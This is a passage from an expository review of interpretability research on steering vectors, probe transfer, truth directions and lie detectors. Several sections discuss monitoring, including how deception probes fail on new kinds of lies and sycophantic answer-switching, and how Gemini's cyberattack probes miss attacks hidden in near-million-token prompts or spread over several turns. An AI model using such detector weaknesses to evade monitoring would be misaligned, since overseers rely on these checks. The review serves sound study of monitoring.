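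To map how the model represents these beliefs, they collected activations for nine means from 300 to 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. They also varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean at 500. Both sets of activations formed smooth curves.

A single multiclass probe with one weight vector for each of the nine means classified them with 0.87 accuracy at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe that separated means of 300 and 350 worked only for nearby means, and its accuracy declined on pairs of higher means. So the mean is easy to read from the activations across the whole range, but the best direction for reading it changes.

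The effects of the mean and standard deviation also did not simply add. Their separate curves, when combined, did not match the activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation.

The steering experiment started from last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and aimed for a mean of 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. Following a curve through the average activations for the intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. Moving the activations along the difference between two probe vectors also distorted the distribution. Following a path based on the whole family of probes distorted it less, at least between 300 and 500.

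Curvature alone does not explain the widening. Suppose, as in the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, that the logits are linear in the final activation. The log probability of a number x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² + constant

Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives the same expression with a mean of 500 and the same σ, so the straight midpoint would be exactly right. Normalisation would narrow the distribution rather than widening it, because the midpoint of two equally long activations is shorter than both, and rescaling it magnifies the logits.

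A more likely cause is that the model's predictions are not exactly normal distributions. For example, suppose each endpoint prediction spreads 0.4% of its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999. Each endpoint's standard deviation then rises only from 100 to about 102, but the midpoint's rises to about 170. Averaging log probabilities makes the midpoint very sensitive to the tails, which barely affect either endpoint. The push came at the last layer, so no later layer could have caused the widening by mishandling an unfamiliar activation.

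The model also produces wide distributions without steering. When the input numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean moved quickly, but the predictions became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight steering failed here because it did not hold the standard deviation fixed.

The curve also used more information than the straight vector. It passed through the average activation for a mean of 500, while the straight vector came only from activations for means of 300 and 700. A straight push aimed at the average activation for 500 would have ended in the same place as the curve.

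### Paths between ordered values

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths with the same endpoints. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They replaced the activation at layer 28 with 50 successive points, either on a straight line between the average activations for two values or on a smooth curve through the averages for all the values in order. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

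Distances along the activation curve also closely matched distances along a similar curve through the model's output distributions, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.999. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.36 to 0.89. The high correlations are partly automatic, because if two curves pass through the same values in the same order at fairly even intervals, the distance between two values along either curve depends mostly on the number of steps between them.

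The smooth curve may not represent anything between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* by steering three models both at an early layer (layer 2 in Llama) and close to the output. As they moved the layer-2 activation steadily around the ring of weekdays, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, and the network's sensitivity had a minimum at each of the seven days. The days therefore behave like separate plateaus, similar to those that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

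The points between two days on the ring do not seem to represent time of day. Clock times turned the activations slightly towards the previous or next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar turns. When Gupta and colleagues pushed the activation along the ring, the model's predicted hour barely changed. A push of the same length in a direction off the ring, taken from real differences between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Following the curve therefore did worse in one of the few comparisons in this literature at equal displacement. The result shows that a fitted curve can pass through points with no intermediate meaning, though it does not conflict with the smooth changes of day that Wurgaft and colleagues found near the output. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which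 proposes another curved method, explicitly does not claim that a true smooth surface exists.

Images offer a better test of intermediate states, because a face can be between young and old. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave the image generator FLUX.1 prompts for five ordered versions of each concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They recorded what one block added to the activations and found that the intermediate versions lay well off the line between the endpoints. On their measure, 0 means along the line and 1 means perpendicular to it. The intermediate versions always scored above 0.4 and usually above 0.7. The paper concludes that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line when the score is above 0.7. But if the measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name suggests, then by Pythagoras's theorem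 the component along the line is still 71% of the displacement's length at a score of 0.7.

Their method, KANSteer, learns a coordinate e(h) that places each activation along the concept, and a curve γ that converts coordinates into activations. The push is

γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the push is αw for every h. This special case is ordinary steering, and the learned curve can be used to measure how far a concept departs from it. Over the full range, 25% of the variation along the curve was nonlinear for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. These shares were smaller over shorter stretches, as expected if the curve is locally straight.

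In the fastest version of FLUX.1, the best straight line left 62% of the real changes in activation unexplained, and the curve left 47%. Steering along the curve also produced images closer to those the model produces from direct prompts. FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, fell from 47.9 with the line to 28.6 with the curve. Ageing lay close to a line. Straight steering still reached its target, but it skipped intermediate stages on the more curved concepts.

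The straight baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. For hair curliness, its predicted changes had a cosine of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.88 for the curve. The curve is 75% linear, so the best line through it should do much better than 0.20. The researchers also chose the best strength for each method separately, without matching displacement in activation space. The curved method changed the images slightly less overall, which suggests that its better results did not come simply from a stronger intervention.

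### One vector on different inputs

A steering vector can work on one input and fail on another even if every concept has a fixed direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to overlap between concepts. Because of superposition, moving an activation along one concept's direction also moves it along others.

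For each input, the hypothesis defines a central axis from the current activation to one from which the model would express the target concept fluently. One can write this axis as a sum of contributions from many concepts, most of which point partly sideways. The sideways parts must cancel because the sum lies along the axis. A vector averaged over many examples will rarely match the axis of a particular input, so it also pushes sideways. The hypothesis describes the most important sideways variation as a plane perpendicular to the axis. In some sectors of this plane, called sensitive sectors, the sideways push favours the target concept and steering works early. In other sectors, it favours competing concepts and steering works late or fails.

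The size of the sideways push is easy to calculate from the axis, but the axis does not determine which sectors are sensitive. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. An axis of (1, 1) could come from equal amounts of the first two concepts or from the third alone. If the first concept is the target, it contributes to the axis only in the first case, so the same sideways push can have different effects in the two cases.

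Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* by optimising vectors for individual prompts at 20 length limits. They took the main direction among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane, then measured how well each point in the resulting cylinder produced a target answer. The sectors that worked well and those that worked badly stayed in roughly the same places as the push along the axis grew. In one example, the prompt was a request for help with a crossword and the push was towards C and C++ programming. At some points in the cylinder the model introduced programming concepts, while at others it still gave crossword tips.

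But a perfectly linear response would also produce stable sectors. If the loss changes at a constant rate across a plane, one side will always be better and the opposite side worse. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that the better side changes from input to input, and that this change explains which inputs fail.

The team also tested 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Keeping more of the vector's sideways part made both the concept and corrupted output appear at lower strengths. The hypothesis predicts this, but doing so also makes the vector longer. If a vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, removing its sideways part shortens it by 70%. A larger push in a fixed direction could also have both effects, so this test does not show that sideways movement has a distinct effect.

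In another test, inputs with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear. The correlation between axis similarity and difference in strength was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. The result is consistent with the claim that the axis does not reveal the sensitive sectors, though noisy judgements of when a concept first appears would also weaken any correlation. The result does not make steering inherently unpredictable, because the gradient at a particular activation gives the response to a small push directly, without knowing which concepts make up the axis.

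Steering can also succeed on one input and fail on another simply because the concept's log-odds start at different values. If a push raises the log-odds by 2 on every input, the concept becomes more likely than not where they start at −1, but not where they start at −5. Researchers can't tell from success rates alone whether inputs differ in their starting points or in their responses to the push, so they need to measure the change in log-odds for each input.

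### A linear map for every input

Two studies offer evidence that transformers are linear in a more limited sense. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) finds a linear system for each input that reproduces the model's output exactly. It does this by holding the nonlinear parts of the calculation, such as attention weights and normalisation factors, at the values they take for that input. We can write the result as

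f(h) = A(h)h

where the matrix A(h) depends on h. This is exact for the original input but does not directly predict the effect of a push. For example, x² can be written as A(x)x with A(x) = x. At x = 3, the frozen map multiplies by 3 and correctly gives 9. If x increases by 0.1, the frozen map predicts an increase of 0.3, but the true increase is 0.61. The frozen map leaves out how A itself changes.

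*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) linearises each transformer block around the trajectory of activations through the layers. A small change δ to the activation entering a block becomes approximately Jδ at its output, where J is the block's Jacobian. The paper then uses linear control theory to choose the steering pushes. The method steers successfully, so the linear approximation can hold for pushes large enough to be useful, at least around the trajectories it uses.

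Neither result implies that a concept has one direction for all inputs. Suppose a vector w measures a concept at the output, and J(h) now describes the response of all the layers between an earlier layer and the output. A small shift δ at the earlier layer changes the log-odds by w · J(h)δ, so the most effective direction for the shift is J(h)ᵀw. If J(h) leaves vectors unchanged for one input and rotates them by 90 degrees for another, both responses are linear, but their most effective directions are perpendicular.

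One direction works well for every input only if J(h)ᵀw points roughly the same way for all of them. This can be true for one concept even if the rest of J(h) varies a lot. Marks and Tegmark's city vector also shifted verdicts about Spanish vocabulary, which suggests that this is approximately true for some directions across some topics.

### Whether curved methods win at equal displacement

How much a curved path can help depends on how far it bends between the start and the target. The following values assume a circular path and a straight push aimed correctly at the target.

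| Angle between start and target | Extra length of the curved path | Largest gap between the paths, relative to the straight distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1% | 7% |
| 51° (neighbouring days) | 3% | 11% |
| 90° | 11% | 21% |
| 154° (three days apart) | 38% | 40% |

For short pushes, the gap shrinks with the square of the distance, so halving the push cuts the gap to about a quarter. A straight push all the way to the target has the same total displacement and final effect as curved steering. Curved steering therefore helps most when someone wants to stop at an intermediate value far from both ends, such as middle age or a mean of 500, but has a vector fitted only to the ends.

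A fixed vector does worse when it is not aimed at the target. On a ring of seven evenly spaced days, the direction for moving one day forward turns by 51 degrees with each day. Monday's vector has a cosine of 0.62 with the one needed on Tuesday and −0.90 with the one needed on Thursday, so even a very small push along it is misdirected on those days. A straight vector chosen for the current day would solve this problem without a curved path. *Curveball Steering* and KANSteer both adapt the direction to the starting point and bend the path, so their results do not show how much of their gain such a vector would provide.

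Robertson and colleagues found that the best steering strengths for concepts such as evil or humour often go beyond the target. A curve has no data to follow there either. Butt and colleagues tested steering beyond the data by fitting a line and a curve to the first three of five stages, then steering through all five. The curve still did better, with an FID of 61.7 compared with 89.1 for the line. But in the fastest version of FLUX.1, a straight line fitted to all five stages scored 47.9, so data covering the whole range helped more than a curved path.

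## Probes tested on new kinds of input, in research and in production

New kinds of input can also move activations outside the data a probe was fitted on, even without steering. Examples include exam questions from another country, lies told for a different reason, and a prompt hundreds of times longer than any in the training set. Researchers check whether the probe still works by fitting it on one population and scoring it on another, which is called a transfer test.

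### Reading a transfer score

A poor transfer score can mean that the best direction is different in the new population, or that the new examples are harder to separate with any direction. To distinguish these cases, one can fit a second probe on the new population and score it on held-out examples from that population. However, the second probe may rely on a spurious correlate found only in the new data.

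Poulis and colleagues tested probes on true and false statements about how many cities on a list are in a given country. With two cities on the list, probes were almost perfect. On five-city lists, a two-city probe had an AUROC of 0.57, but a probe fitted on the five-city statements reached only 0.82. Keeping the old direction therefore accounts for about 0.25 of the drop, and the rest remained even after refitting.

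The same experiments show how hard it is to guess which changes will matter. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" still worked on statements about where cities are, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but the direction failed when the number of cities changed from two to five.

Most transfer tests are less controlled because they move from one published dataset to another, which changes the topic, writing style, length, difficulty and source of the wrong answers all at once. Stacey and colleagues surveyed papers on probes for answer correctness and found that no two used the same combination of new datasets, and that 54% tried only one type of shift. Papers that disagree about whether probes transfer have often tested different things.

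### Style, specialty and source in medical questions

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) varied three of these factors separately. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question and answer in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and casual internet English. They then asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and trained logistic regression probes on the models' activations from the textbook versions.

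On textbook versions of new questions, the average AUROC was 0.775, so the signal was only moderate to begin with. It fell by different amounts as the input changed:

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset, to the medical questions in MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset, to MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 0.21 |

Clinical shorthand was the hardest style for the probes, with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for patients' words. On MedMCQA, the probes averaged 0.56, barely better than guessing.

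The gap between style and dataset is smaller than it appears in the table, because the team chose layers differently in the two tests. They reported results from the layer that worked best on each writing style, but for the new datasets they kept the layer that worked best on the textbook questions. When they chose the layer for the style test using only textbook questions, the average fall was 0.16 instead of 0.10. With the layer chosen this way, changing the style reduced performance more than moving to MMLU did, but less than moving to MedMCQA.

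To find out why MedMCQA was so hard, the team first tested the question format. MedMCQA questions are short, averaging 14 words in the sample, while MedQA questions describe a patient at length. Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as patient descriptions averaging 58 words and left the answers unchanged. The AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original questions, so the question format was not the problem.

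Mishra and colleagues also argue that topic and style cannot explain the loss of 0.21, because their combined effects add up to less than that. They conclude by elimination that the cause lies in how the dataset's items were built, most likely in how the wrong answers were written. A probe's signal would then depend on the structure of the dataset as well as on medical knowledge. But the argument about topic and style is weaker if the figure for style is 0.16, because adding 0.03 for specialty gives 0.19, which is almost the whole loss.

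Another result in the paper's appendix suggests that the wording of the answers was part of the problem. When Claude rewrote both the questions and the answers of the same 100 MedMCQA items, the MedQA probe's AUROC rose to 0.727. The rewriting was meant to keep the wrong answers medically the same, so it should not have helped so much if the main problem were how tempting those answers are. The probe may have partly learned how Claude words right and wrong answers, since Claude had also written its training data. Rewriting may also have made the errors easier to spot, and according to the paper, expanded wrong answers affected results on this set. The probe cannot have relied on Claude's wording alone, because it kept some of its accuracy on the MMLU questions.

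Similarly, the refitting test doesn't show how well a probe can do on the original MedMCQA items. The paper cites a score of 0.766 as evidence that probes work on MedMCQA when trained on it, but that probe was trained on rewritten items and tested on others like them. If these small models can answer fewer of the questions as originally worded, a refitted probe would score poorly on those too.

The probes did not reliably do better on inputs that more closely resembled their training data. Within MMLU, they did better on clinical knowledge, where questions average 11 words, than on professional medicine, where questions average 111 words and look much more like MedQA. On 84 questions members of the public had posted on Reddit, the two larger models' probes scored 0.68 and 0.70, about as well as on Claude's imitation of patients, while the two smaller models' probes scored 0.54 and 0.61.

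Two other findings match the theory of linear probes. First, the difference-of-means direction lost less than logistic regression when the style changed (0.075 against 0.095), and its advantage was largest on clinical shorthand. This would be expected if logistic regression had fitted background variation in the textbook versions. Second, the probe's scores shifted as well as their ranking. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style, so a clinic that set its cutoff on textbook questions could get many wrong results on other styles.

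### Probes for whether an answer is correct

Stacey and colleagues studied probes that estimate whether a model's own answer is correct. They trained more than 2,000 probes, making the training data progressively less similar to the test data while keeping the number of examples the same. In the leave-one-out design, they trained each probe on a mixture of datasets that excluded the test dataset. In the different-task design, they trained probes only on summarisation and tested them on question answering, or the other way round.

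They scored the probes by discarding the answers each probe trusted least and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means that the probe discarded answers in the best possible order, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using small neural networks as probes:

| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer |
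|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out mixture | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The last layer looks like a reasonable choice on the original dataset, but it does much worse than the middle layer on other datasets. Training on varied data also seems to matter more than training on a similar task. For short answers, training on several summarisation datasets worked better than training on a single question-answering dataset, and the difference was larger in Gemma 2 9B (0.30 against 0.11).

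For short answers, a simple alternative that needs no training is to trust an answer according to the probability the model gave it. This method scored 0.57 for Llama, higher than every transferred probe in the table. A probe that beats this method on familiar data may therefore do worse than it on unfamiliar data.

Linear probes trained by gradient descent transferred about as well as neural networks, so giving the probe a curved boundary did not solve the drop in performance on new datasets. In a smaller comparison that averaged two models, the linear probe's score fell from 0.52 on its own dataset to 0.24 in the leave-one-out test, while the neural network's fell from 0.58 to 0.29.

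Linear probes fitted afresh on each dataset could still do well, so the activations contained information about correctness. But the relation between correctness and the activations had changed, as in the Gaussian example where the best direction rotated. To illustrate this, the team projected the activations for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, onto planes chosen to separate better answers from worse ones. The two groups partly separated when the plane was chosen using TriviaQA itself, less so when it was chosen using the leave-one-out mixture, and hardly at all when it was chosen using another task.

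However, a refitted probe may rely partly on features specific to one dataset. In PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the model sometimes answered only "yes" or "no", and these bare answers usually got low quality scores. A probe fitted on PubMedQA can therefore do somewhat better by detecting bare answers, which wouldn't help on a dataset without them. The team found that detecting bare answers was not enough on its own for good performance.

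The heavy losses on long answers also depend on the measure of correctness. The main results use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency with a reference answer. On PubMedQA, a probe trained with AlignScore fell from 0.39 to 0.04 in the leave-one-out test. When a language model graded the test answers instead, the same probe fell only from 0.36 to 0.32. But a probe trained on the language model's grades scored −0.08 under AlignScore, even on its own dataset. The two measures evidently differ on which long answers are good, so some of the apparent failure to transfer may come from unreliable labels. For the probe trained with AlignScore, the different-task result stayed poor under both measures.

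Stacey and colleagues also tried a method that relies less on the probe, and more on the answer's probability, as activations move further from the training data. For short answers in Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 in the leave-one-out test and 0.57 in the other three tests. The answer's probability alone also scored 0.57 in those three, so the method's gain on the more distant data came from not using the probe. The method did not help on long answers.

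### Lies told for different reasons

Lie detectors especially need to work on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, because nobody can collect examples of every kind a model might tell. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes trained on one type of lie averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on that type but only 0.67 on new types. The models tested included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, so the problem is not limited to small models.

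Training on more lies of the same type made transfer slightly worse on average. Scores on new types were steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, although scores on the original type kept rising. The paper suggests that when the training lies come from a system prompt telling the model to lie, the probe may partly learn to recognise that instruction. If so, more examples would make it better at recognising the instruction. More data did help some models with some types of lie.

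Probes scored much higher in *Rift* (2026). *Rift* trained each probe on lies about geography, science or history in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on the other two subjects, and all six AUROCs were 1.000. But the lies in every subject came from the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise it. The result doesn't contradict the audit study, because the probes there had to transfer across reasons for lying rather than across subjects.

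*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests whether using a different probe for each kind of deception improves detection. Across ten datasets, probes based on a general prompt about honesty had an average AUROC of about 0.69. Probes based on prompts about specific kinds of deception averaged 0.797 when the best one was chosen for each dataset, which is still far from reliable. That average is an upper bound because the choice used the test results. Someone monitoring a model would have to choose a probe without knowing which kind of deception to expect.

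### Whether there is one truth direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* helps explain why tests of truth probes give conflicting results. Its main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. For example, a direction learned from facts about the world also separated true from false statements about Frodo. But a language model generated most of these datasets, so they may share stylistic features that make transfer easier.

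The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. To test the first, sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science or maths question, then asked it again after a supposed expert gave a different answer. They counted the model as lying if it switched to agree with the expert. But the expert might have persuaded the model, in which case a probe that tracks the model's beliefs should not detect a lie.

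For the second kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers counted true statements as lies, because true statements broke the user's expectations. A direction for literal truth should rank these examples opposite to their labels, giving an AUROC close to 0. The actual score shows that under this prompt the probe tracked neither literal truth nor whether the model was doing as asked.

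Training on all the domains together produced several general truth directions. The researchers repeatedly fitted a direction, removed it from the activations and fitted another, and the first five all separated true from false across the domains. They then removed the general directions and those shared by groups of domains. Probes fitted on a single domain after this still worked on that domain but were close to chance on the others. A model can therefore contain both general and domain-specific truth directions, and a probe trained on one domain may find a mixture of them.

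The paper also looked for a way to explain which probes transfer to which data. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version that takes the test data into account did so for 98%:

w₁ · Σw₂ / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

Here w₁ is the probe being transferred, w₂ is a probe fitted on the new data, and Σ is the covariance of the new activations. The expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. It is not very surprising that this predicts transfer so well, because if the refitted probe works and the old one gives similar scores, the old one must work too. The expression is still a useful correction to the ordinary cosine, which counts differences along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. But calculating it requires a refitted probe, and therefore labels from the new population, so nobody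 can use it to predict in advance that a probe will fail.

A truth direction can also be more general at one layer than at another. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama 3.1 8B lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much along one that does not. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the direction that does not reverse was stronger. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about whether it has a universal truth direction because they examined different layers.

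A general direction may be good for detecting falsehoods but not for steering. Research on the spectrum hypothesis steered Llama 3.1 8B along both general and domain-specific directions as the model compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the log-probability gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test favoured directions trained on facts, since the general direction also had to cover sycophancy.

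### Detecting attacks in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in its Gemini products. The published figures come from prepared test sets, some built from real traffic, so they don't measure detection rates in live use.

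The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. The ordinary prompts in the training set included traffic from one Google product. The team then tested the probes on coding requests from a different product, and this change alone caused few problems. The simplest linear probe wrongly flagged about 1% of these short requests.

Length was a much bigger problem. The team made test prompts of up to roughly a million tokens by surrounding ordinary and malicious requests with code from public repositories. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several turns.

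| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
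| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

The first linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a malicious request has 500 tokens scoring 4, and everything else scores −2. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is 1, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is −1.997, almost the same as the −2 for harmless code. The probe would miss the attack even if the direction still identified malicious tokens as well as before.

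The linear probe in the table's second row supports this explanation. It was trained the same way but uses the highest moving average instead of the overall average, and it missed only 2% of long attacks. So unlike the medical probes on MedMCQA, the probe that uses the overall average didn't fail mainly because its direction stopped working.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more positions that could trigger a false alarm. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 0.1% for 1,000 tokens but 59% for 900,000. One of the team's probes that took maximums caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

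An attention probe learns which tokens to give most weight. The ordinary version still missed 88% of long attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed this but raised the cost of training 22-fold. Applying attention within windows of ten tokens and using the highest result worked almost as well without any long training prompts. A similar design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search system, missed 5% of long attacks.

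The long prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens, close to the maximum that Gemini accepts. The results therefore show that averaging works for short prompts and fails at extreme lengths, but they don't show at what length it begins to fail. A company whose users typically send prompts of 50,000 tokens would have to test that length separately.

Conversations with several turns remained difficult even though the training data included them. The windowed probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, and the miss rate was 29% after training on long prompts. One likely reason is that the malicious intent is spread over several turns, so no short window contains much of it. The linear probe that scored each conversation by its highest moving average missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The rates for harmless conversations are all multiples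 of 1/61, so there were probably only about 60 of them, and small differences in these rates between detectors mean little.

Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with a language model, so that the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini. By their overall measure of error, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. This arrangement only helps if the probe's wrong scores fall in the range treated as uncertain. In the averaging example, the probe gives a hidden attack nearly the same low score as harmless code, so it would never pass the attack to Gemini.

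## Directions under changed prompts, long conversations and further training

A deployed model's inputs can change even if nobody gives it a new kind of document. Developers rewrite its instructions, and conversations run for many turns. Further training can also change the model after someone has fitted a direction in it.

### Steering vectors under changed prompts

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of steering under changed prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset they computed a difference-of-means vector from activations at the answer token. They then steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with multiples of the vector from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the log-odds of the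 answer that matched the behaviour over the one that didn't. They measured steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to these log-odds against the multiplier.

Even on new questions in the original format, the slope varied widely between inputs. It was often negative, so the vector made the matching answer less likely. In several datasets this happened on almost half of the inputs. Because the team measured changes in log-odds rather than success rates, different starting points can't explain these reversals.

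Some of the variation came from the answer labels. In some datasets the vectors worked better when the matching answer was (A), and in others when it was (B). Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they built the vectors, but this did not remove the bias. Randomising keeps the difference between letters out of the average vector, but later layers can still turn the added vector into a preference for one letter. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the matching answer by 1 and also raises the log-odds of (B) over (A) by 1.5. The total effect is +2.5 when (B) is the matching answer and −0.5 when (A) is. The average effect is +1, but the vector makes the matching answer less likely on half of the inputs.

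The team then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts mostly worked well with the new ones. Across datasets, the rank correlation between the vectors' effects under the original and new prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would equal 1 even if every vector lost half its effect. On average, the vectors did lose some of their effect, especially in Qwen.

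Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, although this relationship was weak. This is awkward for steering, because people often want to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

### What predicts a reliable vector

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict which vectors will work. He studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 other questions.

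His first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall vector. The second is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the vector:

d′ = gap between the projected means / √(average of the two projected variances)

Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Both measures come from the training activations, so one can check them before steering.

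Part of the link with effect size follows from how Braun scaled the vectors. When differences point in many directions, they partly cancel in the average and leave a short vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25 between the differences and the steering vector. Braun added each vector at its original length, so the datasets with poor agreement also received smaller shifts. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because for small shifts the length of the vector changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

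The share of inputs moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector with no consistent effect would move about half of the inputs the wrong way, so a share near 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the vector has the opposite meaning on those inputs. In the six least steerable datasets, the average effect was small, and for some vectors it was negative, which looks more like a failure to steer than a reliable reversal.

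Braun also measured how well the directions found by logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis separated positive from negative examples. Both separated them completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. But this means little, because he measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, far fewer than the activations' 4,096 dimensions.

The thesis tests only one model, and its evidence is correlational. Braun suggests that agreement, separation and reliable steering may all result from the model representing some behaviours more linearly than others.

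### Seven ways to build a vector for one behaviour

Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt to find out whether better training examples would help. Each type included an appended answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or a combination of these. He then tested every vector on the same plain question format.

The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosines between prompt types ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. But no prompt type clearly steered better than the others, and with each type, between 29% and 43% of all inputs moved the wrong way. The vectors also tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types.

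Some of the difference in direction probably arises because Braun recorded activations at two positions that require different computations. When the prompt included the answer, he used the answer token, where the model predicts what follows the answer. Otherwise he used the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer itself.

These results also limit the use of directional agreement as a predictor of reliability. When the prompts had instructions and no appended answer, a vector built from ten pairs was usually almost identical to one built from 500, so the differences from individual pairs must have agreed closely. But these vectors were no more reliable than the others, probably because the pairs in a dataset share much of the same instruction text, which adds a consistent difference that has little to do with how the model answers a plain question. High agreement can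 therefore come from similar training prompts as well as from a consistent direction for the behaviour.

A behaviour can have a single direction even when the vectors that affect it have low cosines with each other. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.26 with the one direction that controls the behaviour, and their remaining components are unrelated to each other, the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.07, even though both work through the same direction.

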